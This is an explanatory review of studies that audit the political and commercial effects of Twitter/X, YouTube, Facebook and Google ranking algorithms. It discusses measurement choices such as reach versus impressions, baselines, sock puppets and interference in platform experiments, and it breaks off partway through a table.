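When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by predicted relevance in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old date-ordered feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The date-ordered group had nearly two million active accounts a day. The study counted how many people in each group saw posts by legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020.

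In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left. In Germany, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Amplification in Canada was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

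When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, however, they detected no difference between parties. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party can share an audience. Suppose each party has two politicians, and the ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In date order, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 people. If the ranking shows the two right-wing politicians to different people but the two left-wing politicians to the same 200 people, the right-wing party's reach rises to 400 while the left-wing party's stays at 200.

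Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on what Twitter's ranking did, but the two groups still affected each other. People with date-ordered feeds saw what people with ranked feeds chose to repost. Huszár and colleagues expect this interference to shrink the difference between the groups, so the true effects are probably larger than reported. Twitter also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing.

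### Counting people or counting views

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, rebuilt the comparison on a simulated platform where they could see every feed. They trained a model on volunteers' likes and reposts, then used it to predict how 6,363 real French Twitter users would react to posts from accounts they followed. For 15 days in March 2023, each simulated user got two feeds. One ranked posts by how likely the user was to like or repost them, and the other was in date order.

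Let rᵤ be the number of posts by some group of politicians that user u sees in the ranked feed on a given day, and cᵤ the number in the date-ordered feed. Twitter's researchers counted people:

Reach amplification = (number of users with rᵤ ≥ 1) / (number of users with cᵤ ≥ 1) − 1

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also counted views, or impressions:

Impression amplification = (sum of rᵤ over all users) / (sum of cᵤ over all users) − 1

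(If the two feeds go to separate groups of people, as in Twitter's experiment, the auditor first adjusts for the groups' sizes.)

Reach and impressions can change in opposite directions. Suppose 50 people each see two posts from a party in a date-ordered feed, while the ranked feed shows three posts each to 45 people. Reach falls by 10 percent, but impressions rise from 100 to 135, or 35 percent. The simulation produced nearly the same result for far-left users and posts from the left-wing party La France Insoumise, with reach falling by 9.7 percent and impressions rising by 34.4 percent.

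*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) compared the ranked and date-ordered feeds of the same American Twitter users in February 2023. Politically neutral accounts reached more people in the ranked feed than in the date-ordered feed, but got fewer views in total.

### Splitting the audience

Across all the simulated users, far-right members of parliament got 69.6 percent more impressions in the ranked feed than in date order, and the right did better than the left, as in Twitter's experiment. The pattern changed when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided the users by political leaning. Far-left users saw 42 percent more posts from communist members and 31 percent fewer from the president's centrist party. In general, the closer a politician was to the user's own politics, the more the ranking favoured that politician. The main exception was that far-left users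 also saw more of some far-right politicians, up to twice as much. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to a shared hostility to elites.

A ranking can treat every party alike and still produce unequal totals, because the total is a weighted average:

Amplification over everyone = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here a₁ is the impression amplification among the first group of users, and w₁ is that group's share of the party's impressions in date order. Suppose a ranking shows everyone 50 percent more of the politicians they agree with and 30 percent less of the others. A party that gets 90 percent of its date-order impressions from supporters gains 42 percent overall, while one that gets half of them from supporters gains 10 percent. An auditor who wants to know which party benefits from the ranking needs the overall amplification, but one who wants to know whether people see more of their own side needs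 the amplification within each group.

The simulation can't show which pattern held on Twitter itself, because it ranked only posts from followed accounts and used the researchers' own model. Evidence from real feeds is mixed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) recorded what 463 volunteers saw. The ranking amplified like-minded accounts by about 21 percent for far-left and centre-left participants. But it showed the 33 centre-right participants 24 percent less from like-minded accounts and 88 percent more from accounts further to the right. Because that group is small, the 88 percent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 31 to 168 percent.

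Efstratiou and colleagues asked whether right-leaning accounts gained visibility because of their politics. In their data, these accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Their advantage over neutral accounts disappeared after adjusting for other differences, including how much agitating content they posted and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, had replied to or reposted them. Left-leaning accounts remained at a disadvantage to neutral ones, so the adjustment doesn't explain the whole gap between left and right. It also changes what is being estimated. If Musk's attention was one of the ways in which the platform favoured the right, adjusting for it removes part of the effect critics were complaining about.

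### How much a fake account follows and reads

Auditors who use fake accounts also have to decide how many accounts each one follows and how far it scrolls. One earlier audit of Twitter used accounts that followed fewer than 60 others, whereas three-quarters of real users follow more than 150. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, this choice made a large difference to how much older the posts in the ranked feed were:

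| Simulated users | Median age of posts, date order | Median age of posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Following 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Following a realistic number | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Reading 10 posts per session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Reading 50 posts per session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

Posts in the ranked feed were almost six times as old as those in date order for users who followed a realistic number of accounts, but less than twice as old for users who followed few. Longer sessions also narrowed the gap, because a user who scrolls further in date order reaches older posts. The volunteers' real sessions had a median length of 30 posts. A fake account that follows few others and scrolls much further than that will therefore understate how much older the posts in the ranked feed are.

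An audit's results also depend on whom its test accounts follow. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) analysed 18 fake accounts that followed people but never liked or posted anything during the 2022 US midterm elections. The ranking moved every group's feed slightly to the right, but the politics of the followed accounts had a larger effect on what each group saw.

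### Two kinds of bot on YouTube

For the preprint *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained 100,000 logged-out sock puppets. Each puppet watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds each, then opened a starting video and followed the "up next" recommendations. The preprint concluded that YouTube directed users, especially on the right, to "increasingly radical content". The published version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), instead reports no meaningful rise in how extreme the recommendations were, but a growing share from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels.

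A bot that always follows recommendations can show where they lead, but not what a person would have watched otherwise. To make that comparison, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one took the first video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

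For people who watched centrist news, the four bots got similarly moderate videos. When a person watched far-right channels, the bots that followed recommendations got milder videos than that person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers.

Both teams could be right. On a scale from 0 (centrist) to 1 (far right), suppose a user's own choices average 0.6 and YouTube's recommendations to her average 0.4. A puppet audit would find that the recommendations lean right, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues would find that they moderate what she watches. The teams also measured different things, and an average score can fall while the number of videos from conspiracy channels rises. Finally, the puppets had watched only political and news videos of a single leaning, which is unusual. In the panel, far-right channels dominated only about 1 percent of the viewing histories that included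 news.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that consumption mostly reflects people's own preferences. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate those preferences, because people probably found some of the videos in their histories through recommendations. The experiment shows what would happen if a partisan let YouTube make every choice, not what she would watch if YouTube had no recommendations.

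### Which settings change the answer?

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) varied one audit setting at a time. Their puppets watched 32 training videos, opened a starting video and followed recommendations for ten steps. Replacing an obscure starting video with a popular one changed the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 or 2.9 million, depending on the training videos, beyond the variation between identical puppets. Replacing all 32 training videos changed it by only 0.8 or 1.8 million.

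Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that when their bots switched from far-right to centrist videos, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The sidebar result is consistent with a recommender that responds strongly to the latest video.

The number of steps mattered even more. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. Auditors who stop at different steps may therefore disagree about whether YouTube promotes popular or obscure videos.

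Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between logging in and relying on browser cookies, between watching 10 percent of a video and watching all of it, or between clicking links and loading their addresses. In each case they recommend the option that takes fewer resources. But they had only about four runs per setting, and their estimates are imprecise. For watching a quarter of each video instead of half, the confidence interval runs from −3.5 to +1.5 million views, which includes effects about as large as some of those from changing the starting video. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also say that logged-in and logged-out bots behaved differently in their own tests. Whether logging in affects the results therefore seems unsettled, which matters because Haroon and colleagues' puppets were logged out.

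### Why recommended extremes may go unwatched

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small simulation to show how recommendations can lead puppets to extreme content that real users seldom watch. The simulation has 600 users, spread from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. Each video has a utility for each user, which measures how well it suits them. Far-left and far-right videos suit a few users very well and most users hardly at all. The recommender has no access to these utilities. It offers each user 20 videos based on what the ten users with the most similar histories have watched.

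When new users picked at random from the 20 videos, they were offered more and more extreme videos wherever they started. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users favoured videos with higher utility, those who began in the centre rarely chose extreme videos, and the recommender rarely offered them any.

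Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that a topic is amplified for a user if it makes up more of that user's viewing than its relative utility:

Relative utility = (sum of the user's utilities for videos on the topic) / (sum of the user's utilities for all videos)

This is the share the topic would get if the user chose from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Compared with this baseline, the system reduced the share of extreme videos on average, even though it steered users who clicked at random towards them.

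The simulation proves that the two findings can coexist, but it isn't evidence that YouTube works this way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran it with only one set of parameters. The simulated users' tastes also never change, so the model can't test critics' worry that YouTube's recommendations change what people want to watch.

### No comparison feed is neutral

Relative utility can't be observed on a real platform, so most audits of Twitter use date order as the baseline. Date order favours accounts that post often. If a user follows one account that posts 20 times a day and another that posts once, the first gets 20 times as many places in the feed. A ranking that showed both equally often would therefore seem to suppress the first and amplify the second.

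Bouchaud and colleagues used a related baseline in their audit of volunteers' feeds, each account's share of all posts from the accounts a participant followed. Relative to this baseline, accounts that posted less than 1.4 times a week gained 162 percent, and those that posted more than ten times a day lost 22 percent. Whether that is a distortion or an improvement depends on whether people who post more deserve more attention.

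Date order also depends on whom people follow, which earlier rankings may have influenced. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulated 100 accounts with the same range of interests, some of which got an unfair boost in the ranking. Each time users saw an account, they had a 5 percent chance of following it. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the ranked feed with date order. When the boost had been constant, they measured no amplification, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that date order favoured them equally. When the ranking had been fair until the comparison, a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as many impressions as date order did.

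Twitter's experiment avoids part of this problem because people in the date-ordered group had never had a ranked timeline to influence whom they followed, though search and account suggestions could still have influenced them. But an audit that compares two feeds for the same user takes that user's follows as given, so it measures only what the ranking adds now. For plainly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the comparison and tracking how often people see that content.

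### What an audit has to report

To compare two audits, a reader needs to know at least the following about each:

- The estimand in full, including whose posts it covers, which users saw them, whether it counts people or impressions, and what the comparison feed was.
- The counts behind every percentage, separately for each group of users, so that others can calculate the other measure or reweight the groups.
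- How any fake accounts behaved, including their training, their starting point, whom they followed, how far they scrolled and whether they logged in.
- How much the results differed between identical accounts.
- Where the political labels came from, and the dates of the data.

The way an audit labels sources can change its result even when everything else stays the same. Huszár and colleagues measured how much Twitter's ranking amplified American news sources, and grouped the sources using two published ratings of media bias. With one rating, partisan sources on both sides gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. With the other, the partisan left gained noticeably less than most other groups. The two ratings largely agreed about which publications were on the right, but often disagreed about the left.

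Audits of the same platform can disagree because the platform changed between them. Legislators' posts gained visibility from Twitter's ranking in 2020, but accounts with an official government label lost visibility in Efstratiou and colleagues' data from 2023. Twitter changed owners in between, but the studies also covered different countries and types of account, so the cause is unclear. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content and misinformation. That may be why Hosseinmardi and colleagues found less cause for alarm than earlier critics, but testing this would require rebuilding YouTube as it was before the change, and they know of no way to do that.

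## What do experiments on real users add?

The audits of X and YouTube mostly recorded what the rankings showed. To measure how a ranking affects people, researchers have to change it for a random group of users and compare them with the rest. This requires real users, because fake accounts have no opinions that a ranking could change.

Sometimes the platform assigns the feeds. Twitter did this when it kept 1 percent of users on a chronological feed, and Meta worked with academics to do it on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. A platform can enforce the assignment and log everything users do, but outsiders have to trust the platform.

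Researchers can also pay users to change a feed setting. This doesn't require the platform's help, but it can test only the feeds the platform already offers, and some participants will switch back to their old one.

The remaining option is a browser extension that reorders the platform's ranked items before the user sees them. Researchers can then test rankings that no platform offers. But people have to install the extension, and it doesn't work in phone apps.

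### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to either the algorithmic feed or the date-ordered one, and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and the rest used date order, so random assignment produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started in date order switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started with the algorithm switched it off. The table compares each group of switchers with similar people who didn't switch.

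| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 (unclear) |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 (unclear) |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (unclear) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (unclear) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (unclear) |

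("Unclear" again means that the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.)

An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on. That is a small shift, but it happened over only seven weeks. Party identification and feelings towards the other party didn't measurably change in either experiment.

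The switching-off experiment was three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain why switching off had no effect. Its estimate for the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, again in a conservative direction. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists. Switching it off didn't change whom people followed, so those users would still see the activists' posts in a date-ordered feed. To check this, the researchers compared what participants' date-ordered feeds would have contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had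 stayed in date order. There was no such difference before the experiment. But the estimate comes from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension, and its interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, which weakens this explanation. The two results come from different people, and those who started in date order had chosen it. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The results held after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for people who use date order, switch it off again, and see whether their opinions went back.

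### Why the Meta experiments could find nothing

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the switch had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Another Meta experiment changed how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and it also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

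Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, so their result should be compared with the right-hand column of the table, where the two studies agree. Suppose activists write 10 of every 100 posts in a user's date-ordered feed. The algorithm raises this to 16, and she follows some of the activists it has shown her. When she goes back to date order, activists write 15 of every 100 posts. Switching the algorithm on added six activist posts per 100, but switching it off removed only one. Lum and Lazovich's simulation had the same problem, because its date-ordered feed still reflected the effects of earlier rankings.

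The Meta result is therefore good evidence that taking the algorithm away from established users does not soon change their politics, though it is only weak evidence about any effect the algorithm had on them earlier.

Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In one such experiment in 2018, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving reduced self-reported support for Trump, although the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

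But the platforms also differ. Compared with date order, X's algorithm in 2023 made conservative posts about 20 percent more common and liberal posts only 3 percent more common. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push users in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues say more evidence is needed on switching the algorithm on elsewhere, and until that evidence exists, their explanation of the Meta result is a plausible guess.

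### Moving hostile posts up or down

Seven weeks of X's algorithm left feelings towards the other party unchanged, which is a little surprising. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), readers said that tweets picked by the engagement-based ranking made them feel worse about their political opponents than tweets in date order did, by 0.17 standard deviations. Reactions to single posts may fade, or the algorithm's other content may dilute them.

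Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's ranking except for hostile political posts, which they moved. The study took place during the 2024 presidential campaign, and *Science* published it in 2025. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about 11 percent of what participants saw at the start.

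After three days without changes, the researchers altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, because the researchers couldn't access all of X's posts. Control groups in both experiments used the same extension and had the same delay of about three seconds when they first opened the feed, but saw posts in X's order.

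The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. The final survey came the day after the study ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling if they saw more hostile posts, and less if they saw fewer, but those differences had gone by the final survey.

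Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group). The two effects were also about equally large, which is a little odd because pushing hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91 percent, while adding more raised it by only 23 percent. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, adding posts would have had about a quarter of the effect of pushing them down. The intervals are too wide to rule that out.

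These results and those of the Meta experiments can both be correct because the interventions were different, although Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* presents them as contradictory. Meta replaced the whole ranking with date order, which changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only one kind of content, so they estimated the effect of a ranking that X could adopt, not the effect of its current ranking.

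X might not want to adopt it. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in how much people used X, but according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes.

### Do people want what the feed promotes?

An extension can also record feeds without changing them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (*PNAS*, August 2026). The study is observational, so it can't establish what caused the patterns it found.

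Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. Some of the earlier audits mixed changes in ranking with changes in sources, but their measure avoids this because it considers only posts from followed accounts.

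The study correlated the order of each user's own values with the order of the values in the posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average was 0.30 for all posts from accounts the user followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For posts the algorithm amplified, the average was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, which seems to confirm the gap between the parties but not the claim that the algorithm works against Republicans' values.

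Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats' replies tended slightly toward posts that didn't (a correlation of −0.07). If people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm counts those replies as interest, it will show them more posts they dislike.

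The evidence for this feedback loop is thin. Replies were 6.8 percent of participants' engagement, which suggests only about 65 replies among the 961 usable engagements from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, went further and reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts point the other way.

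Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that angry replies had been causing people to see more such posts. He added that X had recently given much more weight to replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the study identified a real fault in a ranking that X no longer uses.

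### Performative power

These experiments measure different outcomes, which makes it hard to compare how much influence platforms have. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure. Performative power is how far a platform can change people's behaviour, on average, by its choice of algorithm:

P = the largest value, over all f in F, of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

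Here U is the set of users and |U| is their number. F is the set of algorithms the platform could switch to. For user u, z(u) is a fact about her under the current algorithm, such as how long she watches videos on a topic, and z_f(u) is the same fact under algorithm f. dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for all users.

Because P is the largest effect the platform could have, the effect of any one change is a lower bound on it. For people who used X with posts in date order, we can set z to 1 for those without a positive view of Zelensky and 0 for everyone else. If users don't affect one another, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate implies that X's power over this opinion is at least 0.074, subject to sampling error.

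The formula adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction. If half of a platform's users moved five points to the left and half moved five points to the right, the average effect would be zero, but the performative power would be at least five points. The Meta experiments therefore don't show that Facebook had no power over its users' opinions, even in the short run.

For rankings, Hardt and colleagues connect this measure to position bias. Suppose a platform swaps the first two items on a viewer's page. The causal effect of position, β, is the resulting change in the chance that she picks the item that used to be on top, averaged over all viewers. Their theorem states that P ≥ β if users do not interfere with each other. The proof has three steps:

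1. Let F include every change to the platform's scores that is no bigger than the largest gap between any viewer's top two items. One of these changes swaps the top two for everybody, and P is at least as large as the effect of that change.
2. The total change in what a viewer picks is at least as large as the change for the item that used to be on top.
3. If one viewer's page doesn't affect what another viewer picks, swapping the items for everyone has the same effect on each viewer as swapping them for her alone. The average effect of the swap is then at least β.

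Competition between viewers can break the assumption, but competition between the two items doesn't, because the units here are viewers and moving both items is part of the treatment. For example, a restaurant may be so popular that it turns away more than half of the people who want a table. Moving it down one person's list might halve her chance of eating there. But if the site moved it down everyone's list and demand halved, the restaurant would still be full every night, and the swap would hardly change where people eat.

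Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam as a test case. A score decides which ad goes on top, so the study compared ads just above and just below the cut-off, which are nearly alike except for their position. Being first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21 percent over the second-place average of 0.0233. The search engine's performative power over ad clicks is therefore at least 0.0048, and probably more, since swapping two neighbouring ads is about the mildest change it could make.

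### Reordering Google's results without Google

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used a browser extension called Powermeter to measure how rearranging search results affects clicks. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and revealed the results, usually within about 40 milliseconds. It could reorder or hide parts of the page but never added anything. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 searches by just over 80 people.

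On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. The second figure agrees with the European Commission's finding in the Google Shopping case. When ads or shopping boxes also appeared on the page, the demoted result lost 66 percent of its clicks. The Commission had objected to this combination of demotion and shopping boxes. The effects on Bing were larger, but the estimates were less precise because participants rarely used it.

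Because there were so few participants, the 57,000 searches are weaker evidence about the general public than we might expect from their number. But people were doing their ordinary searches, and the extension randomised the arrangement for each one, so the comparison between arrangements is strong for these participants.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, show how to get from clicks on a page to a rival's total traffic. Suppose 80 percent of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70 percent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that the average loss from demotion across those two positions is 80 percent of the 66 percent measured for the top result. Then Google can influence

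0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30 percent

of that traffic. Only the 66 percent comes from the experiment. The rest are assumptions that an investigator would have to replace with data on the site in question. Hardt and colleagues also warn that power isn't the same as harm. A search engine that couldn't influence clicks would be useless, so a regulator still has to show that the company used its influence in a way that hurt someone.

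### What stays the same when only a few users change

Each of these experiments changed the ranking for a small share of users while everyone else went on posting, selling and advertising as before. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, a few hundred extra people using the algorithm gave conservative activists no reason to post more. If X imposed its algorithm on everyone who used the chronological feed, activists could gain enough followers to give them a reason. News organisations might post less, since their posts appeared 58 percent less often in the algorithmic feed. The effect on opinions could then be larger or smaller than the experiment found.

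Similarly, people who wrote hostile posts lost at most a few hundred readers in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. If X demoted such posts for everyone, writers might tone them down or learn to phrase them so that the language model missed them. Changing the ranking for treated users can also affect the other users, for example when a seller who moves up for the treated group runs out of stock for everyone else.

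The theorem on performative power has the same limit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect that one user's clicks won't affect another's within a short period. Over a longer period, a search engine that learns from clicks may push a demoted site down further for everyone, and the site's owner may buy ads to win visitors back.

A bigger experiment doesn't necessarily solve this. During Twitter's, politicians were still writing for the ranked feed that almost everyone had.

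## How are effects measured when items compete for attention?

An experiment can mislead even if nobody changes what they post, because creators compete for the same viewers. Suppose a small video site gets 100 views a day, split equally between two halves of its creators. The site tests a boost that makes a video one and a half times as likely to be chosen as an unboosted one. If it boosts one half of the creators, they get 60 views and the others get 40, so the boost seems to raise views by 50 percent. If it boosts everyone, each half gets 50 again, so the total effect is zero.

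Changing the size of the test doesn't help. As long as viewers choose in proportion to these odds, a boosted creator gets 1.5 times the views of an unboosted one, whether the site boosts 1 percent of creators or 99 percent. The gap is nearly all a gain for the boosted creators at 1 percent, and nearly all a loss for the rest at 99 percent. The 1 percent test is still useful to a creator considering the boost, who can expect about 49 percent more views, but it is almost no help to the site in predicting what would happen if it boosted everybody.

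### Viewers or creators?

The easiest remedy is to randomise viewers. Half of them see every creator boosted and the other half see no boosts. Each half still gives 50 views, so the estimate is correctly zero. This works for videos, but less well for things that only one person can have, such as a room for the night.

Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, analyse a market where rooms compete for guests. Guests arrive one at a time, and each books the best room still available or leaves. Companies often randomise the larger side of a market to get a bigger sample. Johari and Murthy prove that, as the two sides become very unequal in size, it is generally better to randomise the smaller one.

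With 10 guests and 1,000 rooms, two guests seldom want the same room, so treating one guest hardly affects another. But a badge on half of the rooms can draw guests away from the other half, even if all ten would have booked something anyway. Randomising the rooms also adds little precision, because there are at most ten bookings to learn from. The proof that guests hardly affect one another requires that their favourites aren't concentrated on a few rooms, and it is of little use for markets where the two sides are similar in size.

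### Treating whole clusters

Randomising viewers can't show how creators react, because every creator still has viewers in both arms (the groups that an experiment compares). Experimenters can instead group the people or items that affect each other into clusters, such as cities or countries, and assign each whole cluster to one arm. This design assumes that clusters have little effect on each other. It is also less precise, because the effective sample size is closer to the number of clusters than to the number of people.

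Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured how clustering changes the results of an experiment on Airbnb. They inferred which homes compete from those that people viewed in the same search session, then randomised the experimental design itself. They assigned a fee change home by home in a quarter of the clusters and cluster by cluster in the rest. The treatment raised guest fees for long-standing hosts, while the control lowered them.

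The home-by-home comparison showed that higher fees reduced bookings, but Holtz and colleagues attributed 32.6 percent of the apparent loss to interference. Some guests had presumably moved to a cheaper home nearby. The published version puts the share at 20 percent or more. Both figures are lower bounds because guests can also switch between clusters. A second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, found a significant loss of bookings when comparing individual homes but not when comparing clusters. The difference between the two estimates was too imprecise to be significant, so even a large bias can be hard to detect.

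LinkedIn builds its clusters around individual creators. It puts each viewer in the arm that contains most of what they usually see, as *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* describes. About 30 percent of creators' connections, weighted by past interactions, still led to viewers in the opposite arm. Discarding every creator for whom that share exceeded 20 percent removed 85 percent of creators but lowered the overall share only to 28.7 percent, because the discarded creators' viewers kept watching the remaining creators. LinkedIn reduced the share to below 10 percent by removing the creators with the highest shares in stages and reassigning their viewers each time.

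The paper's procedure first drops the creators with the largest audiences, typically the top 0.1 percent. It then reweights the remaining creators to resemble the whole population, but an auditor can't use it to measure how a ranking change affects the biggest accounts.

### Switching the whole market

In a switchback experiment, everyone gets the same treatment at the same time. The video site could boost all creators on some randomly chosen days and none on the others. It would record 100 views either way and correctly find no effect. Large platforms usually randomise each city and time period separately.

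A switchback experiment works best if yesterday's treatment has no effect today (no "carryover") and people don't act today in anticipation of tomorrow's treatment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides tests of both assumptions, which can also show the minimum time that carryover lasts. Carryover is often present in rankings that learn from clicks, because Monday's clicks help determine Tuesday's order. Longer periods reduce the problem but make the experiment take longer. If a change takes a week to have an effect, each period has to last at least a week.

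Switchbacks also need a lot of data. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, a paper from the delivery company DoorDash, derives an approximate formula for the variance of the estimated effect:

Variance ≈ 4σ²/N + [4σₘ²/(J × H)] × (1 + cv²)

N is the number of observations, J the number of regions and H the number of periods. σ² is the total variance of the outcome, and σₘ² is the part that comes from shocks shared by everyone in a region or period, such as a rainstorm. The coefficient of variation, cv, measures how unevenly the observations are spread across all combinations of region and period. It is the standard deviation of the number of observations per combination, divided by the mean.

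The first term is the variance of an ordinary test that randomises individuals. In the example Pankratev calls typical of a dense, uneven marketplace, each region has 20 observations per period on average, shared shocks make up 20 percent of the variance and cv is 1.5. The switchback then needs 14 times as much data as the ordinary test. Collecting more orders during the same hours barely helps, because they are affected by the same shocks. The company has to add regions or run the test for longer.

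### Randomising both sides

The video site could also randomise viewers and creators together, and apply the boost only when a treated viewer sees a treated creator. The 100 views would then divide like this:

| | Treated creators | Untreated creators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
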